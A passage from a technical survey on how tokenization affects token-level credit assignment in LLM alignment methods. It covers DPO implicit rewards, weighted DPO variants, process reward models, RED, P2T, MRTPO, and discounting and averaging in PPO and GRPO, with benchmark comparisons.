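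Other examples of DPO rewards look worse. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows a school-level math problem in which DPO gave large rewards to line breaks in both the correct and the incorrect answer, but largely did not single out the amounts that mattered, such as "$7" and "$133". In an example from *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), the rewards were nearly uniform, although a few wrong tokens such as "13" did score lower. Both works use their examples to motivate a competing method, so these examples are no more representative than the favorable ones.

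Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, provide broader evidence from a task whose answers a program can check. They trained ten models to turn questions into database queries. When the training data contained only the queries, DPO lowered the accuracy of six models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models they examined closely, the average implicit reward of its own outputs kept rising while accuracy fell. The share of queries that would not run grew from 2.0% to 19.6%. In one failed query, a wrong token that never occurred in the training data received an exceptionally high reward.

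Adding written reasoning steps to the training data largely solved the problem. DPO then improved all ten models, and the implicit reward leveled off when accuracy did. The tokenizer was the same with and without the reasoning steps, so bad segmentation cannot explain the failure.

### Preferences tied to particular tokens

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, offer an explanation for some of these errors. They compare implicit rewards with those of an explicit reward model, the same kind of network with an added output that scores the whole response. They examine how one training step on a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ changes the reward of another response $\bar y$.

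For the explicit model, the change depends only on whether the network's internal representation of $\bar y$ is closer to that of $y^+$ or of $y^-$. Such representations tend to capture meaning, so a paraphrase of a good answer also gains. For the implicit reward, the contribution of the preferred response is proportional to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{|\bar y|} \sum_{l=1}^{|y^+|} \rho_{k,l}\, \langle h_{\bar y_{<k}},\, h_{y^+_{<l}} \rangle,$$

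and the rejected response contributes a similar sum with a minus sign. The sum compares every token of one response with every token of the other. The product in angle brackets measures how similar the contexts before the two tokens are, and $\rho_{k,l}$ depends on the tokens themselves. It is positive if they are identical. If they differ, it can be negative, particularly when each token would have been likely in the other's place. Raising the probability of one token takes probability away from its competitors, and those include its synonyms.

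The derivation assumes that the internal representations stay fixed, but experiments in which they could change agreed with its result. The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with agreement as the preferred answer. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrased answers, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. This is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so training had pushed the implicit rewards for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

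More realistic tests gave milder results. After training on a general set of preferences, explicit reward models usually did better than implicit rewards on paraphrased or translated responses. Implicit rewards did as well or better on new subjects such as math and code, so their weakness is specific to changes of wording.

Segmentation therefore affects learning as well as how a map is read. A different tokenizer changes the number of terms in the double sum and which of them compare identical tokens. A preference learned for one variant of "but" could count against the others. However, a paraphrase changes the words as well as the tokens, so the effect of segmentation alone could be much smaller than these experiments suggest.

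### Token rewards that move during training

A token's implicit reward also depends on when in training it is measured. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked the implicit rewards of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at 15 points during DPO, on 200 fixed examples. They ranked tokens by the size of the reward, ignoring its sign, and compared the top 20% early and late in training. Of the tokens in the early group, 56% were also in the late group. Two random rankings would share 20%, so the early ranking partly predicts the later one, but almost half of its top tokens drop out.

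Zhao and colleagues suggest that misplaced credit, such as the rewards for line breaks, belongs to this early phase, but their data do not establish that. The rankings grew more similar to the final one during training, but a ranking can stabilize and still be wrong. Rewards for line breaks are also not always mistakes. Their own method sometimes gave high credit to line breaks in poems, which makes sense because they are part of a poem's structure.

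They also found that implicit rewards fluctuate most where the reference model is unsure of the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between fluctuation and uncertainty. Segmentation also affects this uncertainty. In the example, one choice among many numbers becomes two choices among digits and a "0" that is certain.

### Giving some tokens more weight

Plain DPO adds up all the implicit rewards in a response with equal weight. Its loss depends only on the total, so it would treat "250" the same way as one token or three if the models gave the number the same probabilities. Several newer methods multiply each token's implicit reward by a weight $c_t$, so that the comparison becomes

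$$\sum_t c_t^w\, \hat r_t^w - \sum_t c_t^l\, \hat r_t^l,$$

where $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and the rejected response.

Se-DPO derives token weights from the implicit rewards. To minimize noise in the comparison, each token's weight should be proportional to the size of its true reward divided by the variance of its noise. A small network estimates the weights from the current implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty, and updates them throughout training. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) also uses per-token log-ratios, as risk scores that flag tokens in rejected responses where the policy is too confident.

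Such weights make the loss depend on segmentation. In the simplest version, each weight equals the size of the token's log-ratio. "250" then contributes $1.10 \times 1.10 = 1.21$ as one token, but only $0.41^2 + 0.69^2 + 0^2 = 0.64$, about half as much, as three digits. Se-DPO also rescales the weights to average 1 within each response, so each extra token with a low weight raises the other weights.

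In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the reference model which of two responses is better and derive token weights from the attention between its one-token answer and each response token. Many of the tokens with the highest average weights are whole words, such as "True" and "No", but others are fragments, such as "idence", "doesn" and "wouldn". The tokenizer splits "doesn't" after "doesn", and the piece that completes the negation is not among the ten tokens with the most weight.

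Both groups compared their method with DPO on Llama-3-8B models. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's responses over those of a version of GPT-4, and MT-Bench grades responses from 1 to 10. The groups used different training and judging setups, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Study and starting model | AlpacaEval win rate, DPO → weighted | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
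|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Instruct, first set of labels | 40.8% → 50.6% | 36.2% → 43.3% | 8.2 → 6.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Instruct, second set of labels | 41.7% → 47.2% | 30.4% → 42.6% | 8.0 → 7.4 |
| Huang and colleagues, Instruct | 44.7% → 58.3% | 54.0% → 52.1% | 6.7 → 7.2 |
| Huang and colleagues, fine-tuned base model | 17.7% → 20.2% | 38.5% → 49.7% | 6.5 → 6.5 |

Weighting raised the win rate in seven of eight comparisons, sometimes by more than ten points. Longer answers explain only part of this improvement for Se-DPO, whose advantage on AlpacaEval in the first row was still 9.2 points after correcting for length. But its MT-Bench scores fell in both settings. With the second set of labels, it scored above 9 for writing and only 3.9 for math. For the fine-tuned base model of Huang and colleagues, the gain on AlpacaEval became a small loss after correcting for length.

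Which tokens get the weight seems to matter. *ConfPO* (2025) trains only on tokens selected by the policy's confidence, which improved DPO's results on AlpacaEval by 3.6 to 5.2 points. Selecting tokens at random did not help. Zhao and colleagues also tried calculating weights once, early in training, and then freezing them, which raised the AlpacaEval win rate in the first row by only 0.4 points. This was an unfavorable test of fixed weights, however, because implicit rewards all start at zero and are especially noisy early in training.

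Researchers disagree about what the token weights mean. Zhao and colleagues interpret a high weight as letting the policy move further from the reference model at that token, while Huang and colleagues interpret it as a stricter penalty for doing so. Yet both multiply the log-ratio by the weight in the same way. The second interpretation fits the algebra better, because a token's reward equals its penalty coefficient times its log-ratio, so a looser penalty should give the log-ratio less weight. The benchmark gains do not depend on which interpretation is right, but they are weak evidence for either derivation.

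### Implicit rewards as a training signal

Implicit rewards can also be used to train a different policy. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), RTO runs DPO to obtain token rewards and then uses them in PPO, while SePO uses implicit rewards to select the key tokens for preference training.

For reasoning tasks, implicit rewards can be learned without preference pairs. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a model on single solutions labeled only by whether the final answer is right or wrong. The model is trained so that the sum of a solution's log-ratios, passed through the logistic function, predicts that label. The running total after each token then estimates value, and the change in that total across a reasoning step is the step's score, called an implicit process reward. Additional training on labels for individual steps brought no further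 improvement. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME, which keeps updating such a model during reinforcement learning, using only the outcomes of the policy's latest responses.

A step's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so it depends less on segmentation than the individual scores do. It also seems more reliable. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) applies implicit rewards to conversations. In one of its examples, the summed rewards for each turn identified the decisive turn after 20 updates, while single-token rewards remained "chaotic" throughout training.

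Implicit rewards summed over steps are still far from accurate. Gao and colleagues tested them with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors in solutions. Rewards from DPO scored 27.8 out of 100, and implicit process rewards trained on outcomes scored 25.4. They attribute the low scores to a mismatch, since training uses only the total reward for a finished solution but locating errors relies on totals for unfinished ones. Their alternative, which trains the running total to predict the outcome after every token, scored 39.1.

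Better credit assignment also improved the policy modestly, raising average accuracy with GRPO from 14.0% using DPO rewards to 16.3% using the new ones. The method keeps the log-ratio and changes only what the log-ratio is trained to predict, so the log-ratio is not the main obstacle to this improvement. However, the method adds another dependence on segmentation, because it divides the running total by the number of tokens so far.

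Chen and colleagues replace the log-ratio with a separate model, trained on preference data, that scores each token. They argue that a language model's probabilities reflect how likely a token is as well as how good it is, so a confident mistake can get a high reward. With PPO, average accuracy on math problems was 4.56 points higher using the separate model's rewards than using those of an existing token-level reward model. The rewards are still assigned to tokens, so they also depend on the choice of vocabulary.

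Tool use raises a further difficulty. When a model writes all the text itself, each token leads to one next state, but when an agent calls a search engine, the next state also depends on what the search returns. A lucky result can raise the value, and that increase can't be credited to any token the agent wrote. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that the value terms then no longer cancel, so the log-ratios of the agent's tokens do not add up to the true reward. The paper still reports that the log-ratio between a model trained with reinforcement learning and its base version is useful for scoring an agent's steps.

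### Tests with different tokenizers

No published study seems to vary the tokenizer, hold everything else fixed and measure how the implicit rewards change. Razin and colleagues tested models from four families with different tokenizers, but these models also differ in size and training data. *CTPD* (2026) uses a token-weighted form of DPO to transfer preferences from a teacher model to a student with a different tokenizer. The method is designed to improve the student, and the paper does not isolate the effect of segmentation on credit.

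Zhang and colleagues' byte-level version of Qwen3.8-27B would allow a fairly direct test. Researchers could run DPO on the original and converted models with the same preference pairs, then compare the total implicit reward each model assigns to each word. If the models agreed on these totals but not on the rewards for smaller pieces, segmentation would affect only the placement of credit, as in the "250" example. If the totals differed, segmentation would also have changed what the models learned.

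## Process supervision and scores spread over tokens

Unlike implicit rewards, a process reward model's scores apply to whole steps, such as one line of a calculation. The model still outputs each score at a particular token, and a developer then has to divide that score among the step's tokens.

### Reading a step's score at one token

A process reward model is usually a language model with an output layer that classifies text instead of continuing it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the training data usually consists of solutions split into steps, each labeled correct, neutral or incorrect. The label belongs to one token at the end of the step, such as a double line break or a special marker. Training ignores the model's output at all other tokens.

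For its process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, Qwen recommends splitting solutions into steps at double line breaks. The user adds a special marker after each step, and the step's score is the probability that the model assigns to the "positive" class at that marker. In Qwen's example, neighbors put 18 pink plastic flamingos on a lawn, paint a third of them white, and later add 18 more pink ones, which leaves 24 more pink flamingos than white. The sample solution mistakenly counts the six white flamingos as pink too and gets 30. Its four steps score 0.99, 0.23, 0.68 and 0.94.

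The mistake is in the second step, which has a low score. The last step scores 0.94 although its answer is wrong, presumably because its subtraction is correct given the earlier numbers. By contrast, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the score at a marker as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem and all steps so far. Under that definition the last score should be near zero. Success probabilities are values, so assigning each step the change in probability as credit makes the credits add up to the total change in value, whereas the sum of separate verdicts on each step has no particular meaning. Zhang's survey treats the scores of process reward models as proxies for credit unless someone has calibrated them against actual continuations.

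Ending each step with a special marker avoids most tokenization problems. Tokenizers separate these markers from the surrounding text before merging anything, so the marker is always a single token that comes after the complete step. Ordinary line breaks, however, can be merged with neighboring characters.

### When a line break merges with a period

A 2025 version of the process reward model trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, tokenizes each step separately, appends the separator's tokens, and puts the step's label on the last of them. Its documented example uses Qwen2.5's tokenizer and the step "11 is greater than 8." The period and the line break after it are separate tokens, and the line break carries the label. If the separator takes two tokens, as in one of Hugging Face's tests for the trainer, only the second gets the label.

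The code for using the finished model works differently. In the documentation, Hugging Face joins the prompt, steps and separators into one text and reads the score at the last token of that text. Suppose the vocabulary contains a single token for a period followed by a line break. The training code never produces this token at the end of a step, because it tokenizes the two characters separately, but the code that reads the score does:

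| | Last tokens of the step | Token that carries the score |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "8", period, line break | line break |
| Use | "8", period with line break | period with line break |

The model would then have to score the step at a token that never had a label in training. This is a constructed example, and no published study seems to measure how often such merges affect process reward models or how much they reduce accuracy. The effect may be small, since the merged token also comes after the whole step and the model can use the same text.

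Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, trained a reward model that scores sentences, with a marker after each sentence. The policy doesn't write these markers, so they had to assign each reward to one of the policy's own tokens. They first tried tokenizing each sentence separately and joining the results, but the joined tokens did not always match those of the whole response, for instance because the tokenizer can encode several spaces as one token. They instead recorded which characters each of the policy's tokens covers, found the token just before each sentence boundary, and gave it the sentence's reward. All other tokens get zero.

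If a token spans a boundary, no token ends exactly there, and the reward has to go slightly too early or too late. The characters involved are normally spaces, line breaks or punctuation, so the error is at most about one token.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a version without markers, which reads the score at the last ordinary token of the sentence. In comparisons scored by a judge model, the policy trained with this version beat the marker version's policy 46.0% of the time, or 50.0% after a correction for length. This suggests that the choice of token at the end of a sentence matters little, although the experiment does not isolate merged tokens.

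### Scores in the middle of a word

Process reward models read from left to right, so the score at a token depends only on that token and the text before it. This is enough to judge a step at its end, but in the middle of a word or number, the characters still to come can change whether the step is correct.

In TRL's example, the second step, "Hence, 9.11 > 9.8.", is labeled "incorrect". Qwen2.5's tokenizer splits it into 15 tokens, including the line break, with two tokens for "Hence" and one for each digit and decimal point. After the first token of "9.8", the text reads "9.11 > 9", which is true. The statement becomes false only with the "8". Before that, even a perfect score could only average over the ways the number might continue. If "9.8" were one token, the text would go straight from "9.11 >" to the false statement, with no intermediate token to score.

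Scores in such places are also untrained when labels exist only at the ends of steps. This matters only if a method uses those scores, and some do. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) judges a step by the reward model's score at its line break minus the score at the end of the previous step. For the first step, it subtracts the score at that step's first token instead. If a solution starts with "Hence", that token may be the whole word or a fragment of it, depending on the tokenizer.

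### Differences between prefix scores

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, read a score after every token. They start from an ordinary reward model for complete responses. Internally, it computes a representation at each token, so the same output layer can score every prefix in a single pass. Each token's reward is the change in score across it:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\leq t}) - R(x, y_{<t}).$$

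These rewards replace the single final score in PPO or a similar algorithm. They add up to $R(x,y) - R(x)$, the score of the whole response minus the score of the prompt alone. The prefix scores serve as the function $\Phi$ from the previous section, so in theory the best policy stays the same and only the timing of the reward changes.

When a word spans several tokens, RED divides the word's total reward among them. Suppose the reward model's score is 2.0 before "9.8", then 2.2 after the "9", 1.0 after the decimal point, and −1.0 after the "8". The three tokens get +0.2, −1.2 and −2.0. As a single token, the number would get −3.0, provided the reward model gave the same scores before and after it. The "9" gets a small positive reward even though it starts a false statement, because the text was still true at that point.

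The prefix scores are the method's weak point. Qiu and colleagues tested a similar method at the level of sentences, rewarding each sentence by the change in a whole-response reward model's score from the start of the sentence to its end. Their own sentence-level policy beat the policy trained on these differences in 76.5% of comparisons, but beat a policy trained on a single final score in only 58.5%. Taking differences therefore seems to have made the reward worse. They conclude that reward models trained on full responses make errors on incomplete ones. Prefixes that end inside a word are even less like the training data than those that end with a sentence.

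Li and colleagues nevertheless found improvements. They compared PPO with and without RED on general questions and on summaries of Reddit posts, using GPT-4 to judge each trained model against its starting point. RED raised the average score from the reward model in all six settings. GPT-4's verdicts were more mixed:

| Task and model | PPO, wins / losses | PPO with RED, wins / losses | Change in margin |
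|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA-7B | 33.5% / 31.5% | 59.5% / 20.5% | +37.0 |
| Questions, Llama-3-8B | 38.0% / 25.5% | 44.5% / 31.5% | +0.5 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% / 22.0% | 33.5% / 28.5% | −1.5 |
| Summaries, LLaMA-7B | 56.5% / 41.5% | 65.5% / 32.5% | +18.0 |
| Summaries, Llama-3-8B | 79.0% / 19.5% | 78.5% / 21.5% | −2.5 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-7B | 61.5% / 30.5% | 67.0% / 23.0% | +13.0 |

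The margin grew a lot in three settings and barely changed in the other three, where RED mostly replaced ties with a mix of wins and losses.

Li and colleagues also added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last one to keep the total unchanged. Even with noise as large as the normal spread of rewards within a response, RED did better than a single final score. Random noise raises and lowers each token's reward equally often, so it averages out over many responses. The test doesn't cover consistent errors, such as a reward model always scoring certain half-written words too low.

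### Tracing a score back through the reward model

A second approach estimates how much the score would change if a token were missing. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called P2T ("process to token"). It takes the score $R_s$ that a process reward model gives to a step $s$ and estimates the influence of each token in that step. A token's influence is the drop in the score after replacing it with a "null" token that carries no content, which keeps the number of tokens the same.

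Testing every token this way would take one pass through the reward model per token. P2T instead uses the gradient of the score with respect to the model's input. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, the list of numbers that represents it inside the reward model, and $e_\varnothing$ that of the null token. The influence is approximately

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R_s \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing),$$

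and one forward and one backward pass give the values for all tokens in the step. P2T then ignores the signs, computes each token's share of the total influence in the step, and sets the token's reward to

$$r_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_{j \in s} |I_j|},$$

with $\eta = 0.5$ by default. Finally, it adds this reward to the token's usual GRPO advantage.

Cutting a word into more tokens increases the magnitude of a step's total reward, because every token receives the term $R_s$ in full. If the step "Hence, 9.11 > 9.8." scores −1, its 15 tokens receive −15.5 in total. If each number were a single token, the step would have 10 tokens and receive −10.5. The part that depends on influence is −0.5 in both cases.

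Second, tokenization changes the shares. Replacing one piece of a word is a different test from replacing the whole word, because the remaining pieces may make the missing one obvious or may be meaningless without it. Ignoring the signs of the influences distorts the shares further. Suppose two pieces of a word have influences of +2.0 and −1.5, and the other tokens in the step have absolute influences that add up to 6.5. The word gets 35% of the step's extra reward. If the word were one token with an influence of +0.5, it would get about 7%.

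Without signs, a token that makes a bad step look better also gets an extra penalty. Wu and colleagues tried a version that keeps the signs, but it did slightly worse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in several variants and averaged accuracy over seven sets of math problems:

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO with the final outcome only | 48.0% |
| Plus each step's score, equal for all its tokens | 50.6% |
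| Plus P2T's shares, with signs | 52.6% |
| Plus P2T's shares, without signs | 53.8% |

More than half of the gain over plain GRPO thus came from distributing the score within steps. Yet in a step of 100 tokens, the shares raise or lower the average token's reward by only 0.5%, so such a large gain is hard to explain unless a few tokens have most of the influence.

The choice of null token mattered about as much as the shares did. Accuracy was 53.8% with the padding token, which almost never occurs within a response, and 52.5% with the average of all embeddings in the vocabulary. With the end-of-turn token it was 50.3%, no better than equal credit within steps. Wu and colleagues suggest that an end-of-response marker affects the judgment itself because it is closely tied to whether the solution is complete.

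### A less favorable comparison

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested RED and P2T against plain GRPO. All runs started from the same version of Qwen3-14B and used a reward model that scores whole responses. The paper's own method, DATC, also uses the reward model's gradients, but it gives a token more weight if the change GRPO is about to make to its probability should raise the reward. DATC requires the policy and the reward model to share a tokenizer.

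| Method | Reward model's score | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 10.87 | 37.4% | 28.5% | 7.70 |
| P2T | 10.96 | 36.4% | 29.7% | 7.66 |
| RED | 6.14 | 13.2% | 22.3% | 6.93 |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.6% | 39.3% | 7.99 |
| DATC with shuffled weights | 10.73 | 32.6% | 27.0% | 7.51 |

When Hu and colleagues compared P2T and RED with their own method, P2T made almost no difference, and RED did much worse than giving every token the same credit. RED's low score from the reward model is striking because, in theory, RED has the same best policy as the original reward. However, Hu and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, and they used neither as it was used in its original paper. RED's best results came with PPO, and P2T's with a process reward model on math problems. Still, the results suggest that the gains from either method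 depend heavily on the setting.

### Replaying the response with the verifier's information

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MRTPO, a method that needs no reward model. It is for tasks in which several programs check different aspects of a response. When a model writes a database query, for example, one program checks the format, another whether the query runs, and a third whether it returns the right result. MRTPO builds on GDPO, a variant of GRPO that computes a separate advantage for each program's reward, adds the advantages up, and gives the sum to every token.

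MRTPO distributes each advantage in four steps:

1. It writes down the information behind each reward as text, such as the required format, the database's error message or the correct query.
2. It feeds the finished response through the policy twice. The first prompt includes the information for all rewards, and the second leaves out the information for reward $k$.
3. At each token, it compares the two sets of probabilities for the next token. The measure is $q_{k,t}$, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, scaled to run from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely different ones.
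4. It multiplies the advantage for reward $k$ by a weight for each token,

$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\, \frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k},$$

where $\bar q_k$ is the average of $q_{k,t}$ over the response and $\beta$ is 0.5. The weights average 1, so the response keeps its total credit.

In one of Zhai and colleagues' examples, a query reads from a nonexistent table, "telefone", instead of "phone". Adding the error message changes the policy's predictions mainly at "telefone", so most of the penalty for the failed query goes there.

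Suppose the tokenizer splits this name into "tele" and "fone". With the error message in the prompt, the policy would probably avoid "tele". But the replay feeds in the response as written, and after "tele", "fone" may be nearly certain with or without the message. The first token then gets the extra weight. If a query used the column "singer_id" instead of "singer_name", and both names began with the same token, a later token would get the extra weight. As with implicit rewards, credit goes to the token where the response first differs from the alternative.

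The number of pieces a word is split into also changes its total weight. Suppose a response has 40 tokens with an average $q$ of 0.1, and the table name is one token with a $q$ of 0.6. Its weight is 3.5, or 8.8% of the response's total. If the name is instead three tokens with $q$ values of 0.6, 0 and 0, their weights are 3.65, 0.5 and 0.5, or 11.1% of the total. Each extra piece adds the minimum weight of 0.5 and lowers the average $q$ used to weight the other tokens. The square root increases the total further when a divergence is spread over several pieces. A single divergence of 0.36 gives a $q$ of 0.6, but two divergences of 0.18 give 0.42 each, or 0.85 together.

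Zhai and colleagues examined which tokens receive the weight in tasks with many explicit instructions. When an instruction required the response to end with a certain phrase, the phrase made up 4.4% of the tokens and received 39.6% of the total difference for that reward, measured with Qwen2.5-7B. Across all types of instruction that the responses satisfied, the relevant passages made up 10.1% of the tokens and received 27.6% of the difference. The relevant passages thus received much more than their share of the tokens, but most of the difference still fell outside them.

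MRTPO improved on GDPO modestly but consistently. Average accuracy on database queries, over three training runs each, rose from 67.3% to 68.6% for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 71.6% to 73.2% for one with 7 billion. On IFBench, which tests kinds of instructions that did not occur in training, accuracy rose by 2.4 and 3.2 points for two models. For calls to external tools, the final results were close, but MRTPO learned the required format much faster, producing it in 97% of cases after ten training steps, compared with 2% for GDPO. Each training step took 10% to 20% longer with MRTPO.

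### What shuffling the weights tests

To test whether the placement of the weights mattered, Zhai and colleagues shuffled them within each response, so that each weight applied to a random token. With the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on database queries fell from 73.2% to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO's 71.6%. Using one unshuffled set of weights for all three rewards gave 72.6%, so much of the gain came from finding important positions, and the rest from treating the rewards separately. Hu and colleagues' shuffled version of DATC also fell below GRPO on all four measures.

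These controls show that position matters, but not that tokens are the right unit. Shuffling moves weight from a table name to a formatting tag or a word in the reasoning, which would be just as harmful to a method that weighted whole words or phrases. A test of the unit itself would give every token in a word the word's average weight and check whether the gain remains. It might well remain, because the passages where Zhai and colleagues found the weight, such as closing phrases and column names, are often several tokens long.

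*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) starts from the text instead. A strong language model marks the passages relevant to an instruction, a program maps them to tokens, and a smaller model learns to predict the resulting token labels. In its training data, all pieces of a marked word have the same label, regardless of how the tokenizer splits it.

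## Discounts, averages and penalties counted in tokens

Once every token has a reward, a training algorithm combines those rewards into an update. Discounting, averaging, clipping and penalties can each make that update depend on the number of tokens, and the size of the effect depends on the formula.

### Signals that fade with every token

PPO usually estimates advantages with generalized advantage estimation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2GRAD*, write the advantage of token $t$ as

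$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \geq 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the token's own reward plus the change in estimated value across it. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards worth less. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how far the estimate relies on later events in the response instead of on the value network's predictions. Both are at most 1, and the estimate multiplies each later $\delta$ by $\gamma\lambda$ once per token of distance from $t$.

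With a product of 0.95, an event 20 tokens later is weighted by $0.95^{20} = 0.36$. If a finer tokenizer splits the same text into 50 tokens, the weight falls to $0.95^{50} = 0.08$. The finer tokenizer would need a product of about 0.98 to give the event the same weight as before.

The effect depends on which parameter causes the fading. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the value estimates are accurate, the later terms average out to zero, so a low $\lambda$ loses nothing on average. If the estimates are poor, a low $\lambda$ replaces the actual outcome with the value network's errors, and more completely when there are more tokens. This is a realistic worry, since the ordinary PPO critic tested in *TPPO* predicted changes in success rate no better than guessing. A $\gamma$ below 1 changes the goal itself by discounting a reward more when it arrives after more tokens, so training favors text that the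 tokenizer encodes in few tokens.

*TEXT2GRAD* turns written critiques into token rewards. A language model marks the passages that a critique praises or faults, and each token gets +1 in a praised passage or −1 in a faulted one. Wang and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.95, a reward placed 20 tokens before the end has about 2.8 times the weight it would have at the end. If the same text were split into 50 tokens instead of 20, it would have about 13 times the weight. The token count also changes a passage's total reward. In one example, the critique faults the phrase "first time author", which gets a total of −3 if it is split into three tokens and −5 if it is split into five.

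### Commands as single actions

Discounting is a bigger problem for agents, which write commands such as "turn on the TV" and get a reward only after a complete command. *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (Wen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when every token counts as a time step. After $j$ tokens of a command with $|a|$ tokens, discounting within the command multiplies the value by $\gamma^{|a|-j}$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the value after the first token is 81% of what it should be for a five-token command and 0.15% for a 128-token program.

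The agent also learns to prefer commands with few tokens. If two commands have the same effect but one has five tokens and the other ten, the reward is worth 0.81 at the first token of the shorter command and 0.63 at the first token of the longer one.

The solution of Wen and colleagues, called POAD, discounts only between commands. Let $V_j$ be the estimated value after the first $j$ tokens of a command, $R$ the command's reward and $V'$ the value at the start of the next command. Training moves each estimate toward the one after it, and only the last step has a discount:

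$$V_j \leftarrow V_{j+1} \;\text{ inside the command,} \qquad V_{|a|} \leftarrow R + \gamma V' \;\text{ at its end.}$$

Each token still gets credit for the change in value across it, and these changes telescope to the same total for the command.

POAD did better than token-by-token discounting in a simulated kitchen and household, where commands had 5 to 10 tokens. The gap was larger on data science coding, where actions had up to 128 tokens. The formula predicts the larger gap, but coding also differs from housework in other ways. In a more direct test that changed only the discount inside commands, token-by-token training fell further behind POAD as that discount went from 0.95 to 0.5. POAD, which has no discount inside commands, did much worse when the discount between commands was removed too.

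Wen and colleagues also tested the trained agents on six new variants of a household task, and POAD earned the highest return on five. Its largest lead over token-by-token discounting was on laundry (0.70 against 0.57), but it lost on washing plates (0.71 against 0.75).

TWOSOME, one of the rival methods, instead adjusts for length when choosing among allowed commands, dividing each command's log-probability by its number of tokens or words. When dividing by tokens, a command with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.10 if it has two tokens and 0.32 if it has four, before rescaling. Counting words avoids this dependence on the tokenizer.

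### Three ways to average

GRPO has no discount, because it gives every token in a response the same advantage. There the token count enters through the average. Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the loss of token $t$ in response $i$, and $G$ the number of responses to a prompt. GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, divide the same sum differently:

$$\text{GRPO: } \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} \ell_{i,t} \qquad \text{DAPO: } \frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \ell_{i,t} \qquad \text{Dr. GRPO: } \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \ell_{i,t}$$

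The first two formulas are from *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026). The third, whose constant $C$ does not depend on the actual lengths, is from *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a paper on finding objects in crowded images. DAPO's formula counts the tokens in one group of responses, but trainers can also count them across a whole batch.

Suppose two responses have the same content, but one has 100 tokens and the other 250. The table uses a constant of 2,000 for Dr. GRPO.

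| Method | Weight of a token in the 100-token response | Weight of a token in the 250-token response | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.0050 | 0.0020 | 50% / 50% |
| DAPO | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 29% / 71% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 29% / 71% |

GRPO looks like the neutral choice here, but the weights are misleading because tokens differ in how much gradient they carry. The gradients of a response's tokens add up to the gradient of its whole log-probability:

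$$\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

If the model assigned the text the same probability under both segmentations for all parameter values, this sum would be the same for both. Many of the extra tokens would have a probability near 1, and Schwab (2026) notes in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* that a step with probability 1 contributes nothing to the gradient.

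Under this assumption, Dr. GRPO gives both responses the same influence, even though the finely split one has 71% of the weight. GRPO divides the sum for the finely split response by 250 instead of 100, so that response has 40% as much influence. DAPO also gives both responses the same influence, but splitting one raises the total from 200 tokens to 350, which lowers every token's weight by 43% and so weakens both.

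By contrast, a response that is longer because it contains more reasoning has more real choices. Its summed gradient will therefore usually be larger, and equal token weights then give it more influence.

### What length weighting does to training

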